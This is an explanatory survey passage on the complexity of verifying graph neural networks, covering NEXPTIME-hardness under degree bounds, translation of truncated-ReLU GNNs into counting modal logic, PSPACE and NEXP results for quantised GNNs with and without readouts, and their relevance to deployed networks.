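*Degree-Bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) proves that exponential time is unavoidable in general. The theorem covers local GNNs that sum over neighbours and use the truncated ReLU τ, which cuts values off at 0 and 1, on graphs with rational labels. It holds even when the degree bound d is 3. Together with an upper bound from Sälzer's 2025 doctoral thesis, it makes the problem NEXP-complete when the degree bound is written in unary. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and Sälzer credits the idea of the proof to the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

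The proof encodes a run of a Turing machine in the labels of a graph. Three numbers describe each moment of the run: one for the tape to the left of the machine's position, one for its state and current symbol, and one for the tape to the right. If the tape symbols are 1 and 2, with 1 as the blank, then a tape that starts with 2 and is otherwise blank becomes the base-4 fraction 0.2111…, which equals 7/12. Every valid tape gives a number x from 1/3 to 2/3, and removing its leading symbol a changes x to 4x − a. For x = 7/12, removing the correct symbol, 2, gives 1/3, which is the number for a blank tape. Using 1 instead would give 4/3, which is out of range. A small ReLU network can therefore check one step of the machine.

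To check 2ʰ steps, the reduction arranges them in a binary tree of height h:

- The root's label contains the first and last moments of the run.
- Each inner node's label contains the two ends of a segment, and its two children contain the two halves of that segment.
- Each leaf's label contains a single step.

Every inner node checks that its children's segments meet in the middle and have the right outer ends. It can read both children from a single sum because the labels use separate coordinates for different levels and for left and right children. Then h more layers pass any errors up to the root. With one more layer for the output, a GNN with 22 layers can check a run of more than a million steps. No node needs more than three neighbours, a parent and two children.

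A machine that runs for exponentially many steps can write on exponentially many tape cells, so the labels may need exponentially many digits. Sälzer shows that the degree-bounded problem is in PSPACE if the labels come from a fixed finite set, such as colours.

### From a network to a formula

Another approach leaves the number of neighbours unlimited and restricts the activation. Suppose the initial labels contain only 0s and 1s, all weights are rational, and the activation is the truncated ReLU. Every value in a given layer then lies between 0 and 1 and is a multiple of some fixed fraction, so only finitely many values can occur, however large the graph. An irrational weight such as √2 would allow infinitely many values.

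Benedikt and colleagues use this fact to translate GNNs into a modal logic with linear counting constraints. A formula in this logic is true or false at each node. Formulas are built from colours, "and", "or", "not", and linear inequalities on the numbers of neighbours that satisfy simpler formulas. For example, a formula can express that a node has at least twice as many red neighbours as blue ones. If the GNN has a readout, the inequalities can also count nodes in the whole graph.

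Consider a GNN with two layers on undirected graphs whose nodes are red, blue or uncoloured:

1. Each node computes p = τ((r − b)/2), where r and b are its numbers of red and blue neighbours.
2. Each node computes y = τ(s − 1), where s is the sum of p over its neighbours.

The GNN accepts a node if y ≥ ½. The value p is 1 if r − b ≥ 2, ½ if r − b = 1, and 0 otherwise. Accepting a node requires s ≥ 3/2, so the GNN is equivalent to the formula

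#(r − b = 1) + 2·#(r − b ≥ 2) ≥ 3,

where # counts the neighbours that satisfy the condition in brackets.

If a red node has two uncoloured neighbours, one of which has a second red neighbour, then the two uncoloured nodes have p = 1 and p = ½, so s = 3/2 and the GNN accepts the red node. The left-hand side of the formula is then 1 + 2 = 3.

The translation also works in the other direction. If a and c are 1 for true formulas and 0 for false ones, τ(1 − a) computes "not" and τ(a + c − 1) computes "and". For an integer count n, τ(n − k + 1) is 1 if n ≥ k and 0 otherwise. So the truncated ReLU is at least as expressive as any other eventually constant activation, meaning one that is constant below one threshold and above another.

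### Searching a tree one branch at a time

For local GNNs, the resulting formulas belong to a logic that Bednarczyk and colleagues proved decidable in 2021. Reachability is therefore decidable for local GNNs with any computable eventually constant activation. But the formula can be exponentially longer than the network, because a single weight 1/k allows k + 1 different values, while k has only about log k digits.

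Benedikt and colleagues prove, without writing out the formula, that reachability is PSPACE-complete for the truncated ReLU. Their algorithm looks for a tree whose root is accepted. Trees are enough because any graph with an accepted node can be unfolded from that node into a tree, and a local GNN with L layers gives the root the same output as the original node. The tree has one node for every path of length at most L that starts at the original node and never immediately retraces an edge.

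A node in the tree may still have an enormous number of children, but it receives only sums over them, so the number of children of each kind must satisfy a short list of linear constraints. If the constraints have a solution, they have one that uses only polynomially many kinds of children and counts with polynomially many digits. If a node needs a million identical children, the algorithm stores the number and checks only one of them. It then discards that part of the tree and moves on to the next kind, so it never keeps more than one branch in memory.

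PSPACE-hardness comes from ordinary modal logic, whose formulas can express "some neighbour satisfies φ" and "all neighbours satisfy φ". Nesting these formulas can force a tree to contain exponentially many nodes. Each level of nesting needs more network layers, and for a fixed number of layers the problem is only NP-complete.

### Directions and readouts

The table gives the complexity of reachability in exact arithmetic, for initial labels of 0 or 1 and graphs of any size. The results for both edge directions also apply to undirected graphs.

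| Activation | Local, outgoing edges only | Local, both directions | With readout, outgoing edges only | With readout, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated ReLU | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Eventually constant | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| ReLU | NEXP-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The 2024 paper left open which cases with a readout are decidable. Benedikt, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification*, show that the corresponding logic is decidable when nodes can read only outgoing edges. For integer weights and the truncated ReLU, Schwarzentruber shows that the matching logic is NEXP-complete on directed graphs and undecidable on undirected ones.

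The main theorem of the 2026 paper is that reachability is decidable for GNNs that can read edges in both directions and use the truncated ReLU, as long as each layer uses either sums over neighbours or a readout, but not both. Equivalence of two such GNNs is also decidable. This covers the common design in which local layers come first and a readout then produces the result for the whole graph. Benedikt and colleagues give no tight complexity bound for this case.

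The undecidability proof for the truncated ReLU multiplies two numbers by comparing a node's number of edges with the number of nodes of some colour in the whole graph. This comparison must happen within a single layer, because the truncated ReLU would cut each number off at 1 before the next layer. It is therefore impossible if sums over neighbours and readouts over the whole graph are in separate layers. With the ordinary ReLU, the comparison is still possible, since one layer can store the total from a readout and the next can compare it with a sum over neighbours.

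### Finite-width numbers

Computers run GNNs in finite-width arithmetic, which limits every value regardless of the activation function. In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) study local GNNs on directed graphs, where each node sums over its outgoing neighbours. The specification consists of linear inequalities on the marked node's label and output. The bit width is written in unary, unlike in the PSPACE-hardness proofs for quantised feedforward networks.

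One example is a GNN that detects bots in a social network. It gives an account that sends x messages per minute a first score of max(0, x/125) and a second score equal to the total number of messages from its friends divided by 1,000. The property that every account with x ≥ 100 has a first score of at least 0.6 holds, because those accounts score at least 0.8. If the property required at least 0.9 instead, an account with x = 100 would be a counterexample.

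The algorithm that proves membership in PSPACE starts at the marked node and guesses each value the network computes there. If a sum over neighbours has to be 1,000, for example, the algorithm can guess four neighbours with the value 250 each. It then checks these neighbours one after another and, as before, keeps only one branch in memory. The number of neighbours can be unlimited, because the algorithm only has to remember the running sums while adding up their values, and these sums have finitely many possible values. If the same sums occur twice, it can leave out the neighbours in between.

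This works for every activation function computable in polynomial space, including the ordinary ReLU. Finite-width arithmetic therefore removes the difference between bounded and unbounded activations that exists under exact arithmetic.

The proof of PSPACE-hardness again uses modal logic. It works even if the only numbers available are the integers from −2 to 3, which fit in three bits, and larger sums saturate. If every node has at most two outgoing neighbours, the proof needs only 0, 1 and 2. Using fewer bits per number therefore doesn't bring the problem below PSPACE. However, verification is in coNP if the number of layers is fixed and the instance includes a bound, written in unary, on the number of neighbours.

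### The cost of a readout

*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) adds a readout to this model. Reachability remains decidable but becomes NEXP-complete, so proving that a property holds for all graphs is coNEXP-complete.

With a readout, an algorithm can no longer check one branch and then discard it, because every node contributes to a global sum that affects every node. The proof of membership in NEXP groups nodes by type, where a type lists the values of all parts of the calculation at a node. The number of types is finite but can be exponential. A certificate must include the number of nodes of each type in the graph so that the global and local sums can be checked.

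Chernobrovkin and colleagues obtain the lower bound from the problem of tiling an exponentially large grid. A readout helps because it can fix the number of nodes. If the labels contain coordinates in a grid with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, every square has at least one node, and the graph has exactly 4ⁿ nodes, then each square has exactly one node. That node can compare its tile with those of the squares above it and to its right. Without the readout, copies of the same square could appear in different branches with different tiles.

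A readout adds little computation to running a GNN, since a second set of edges joining every node to every other could replace it. It makes verification harder because the algorithm has to search among graphs in which that second set is complete.

If the input includes a bound on the number of nodes, written in unary, reachability is NP-complete even with a readout. Chernobrovkin and colleagues provide a prototype verifier for this case.

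### Which assumptions fit deployed networks

The assumption of finite-width numbers fits practice best. Sälzer and colleagues point out that PyG, a standard library for GNNs, uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers. Narrower numbers can also be accurate enough. When Chernobrovkin and colleagues converted trained GNNs with readouts to 8-bit weights, accuracy generally changed by at most 1%. On a benchmark of protein interactions, accuracy fell markedly only at five bits and below.

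A bound on the number of neighbours is realistic in chemistry, where a carbon atom has at most four, but not in social networks, where some accounts have millions of connections. The NEXP-hardness theorem for bounded degree has little bearing on deployed systems, because its labels can need exponentially many digits. Labels of fixed width can take only finitely many values, so Sälzer's PSPACE bound applies to them.

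The truncated ReLU is mainly useful for the proofs. Practitioners more often use the ordinary ReLU, for which the corresponding problems in exact arithmetic are mostly undecidable. Whether a GNN reads edges in one direction or both depends on the data. Chemical bonds, for instance, have no direction. Many graph classifiers already separate local layers from the readout.

The number of layers may matter more than any of this. The PSPACE-hardness proofs rely on networks whose depth grows with the instance, but Chernobrovkin and colleagues' experiments used networks with one to three layers. On graphs with at most four neighbours per node, a three-layer local GNN computes one node's output with at most 23 single-node layer calculations: 17 for the first layer, five for the second and one for the third.
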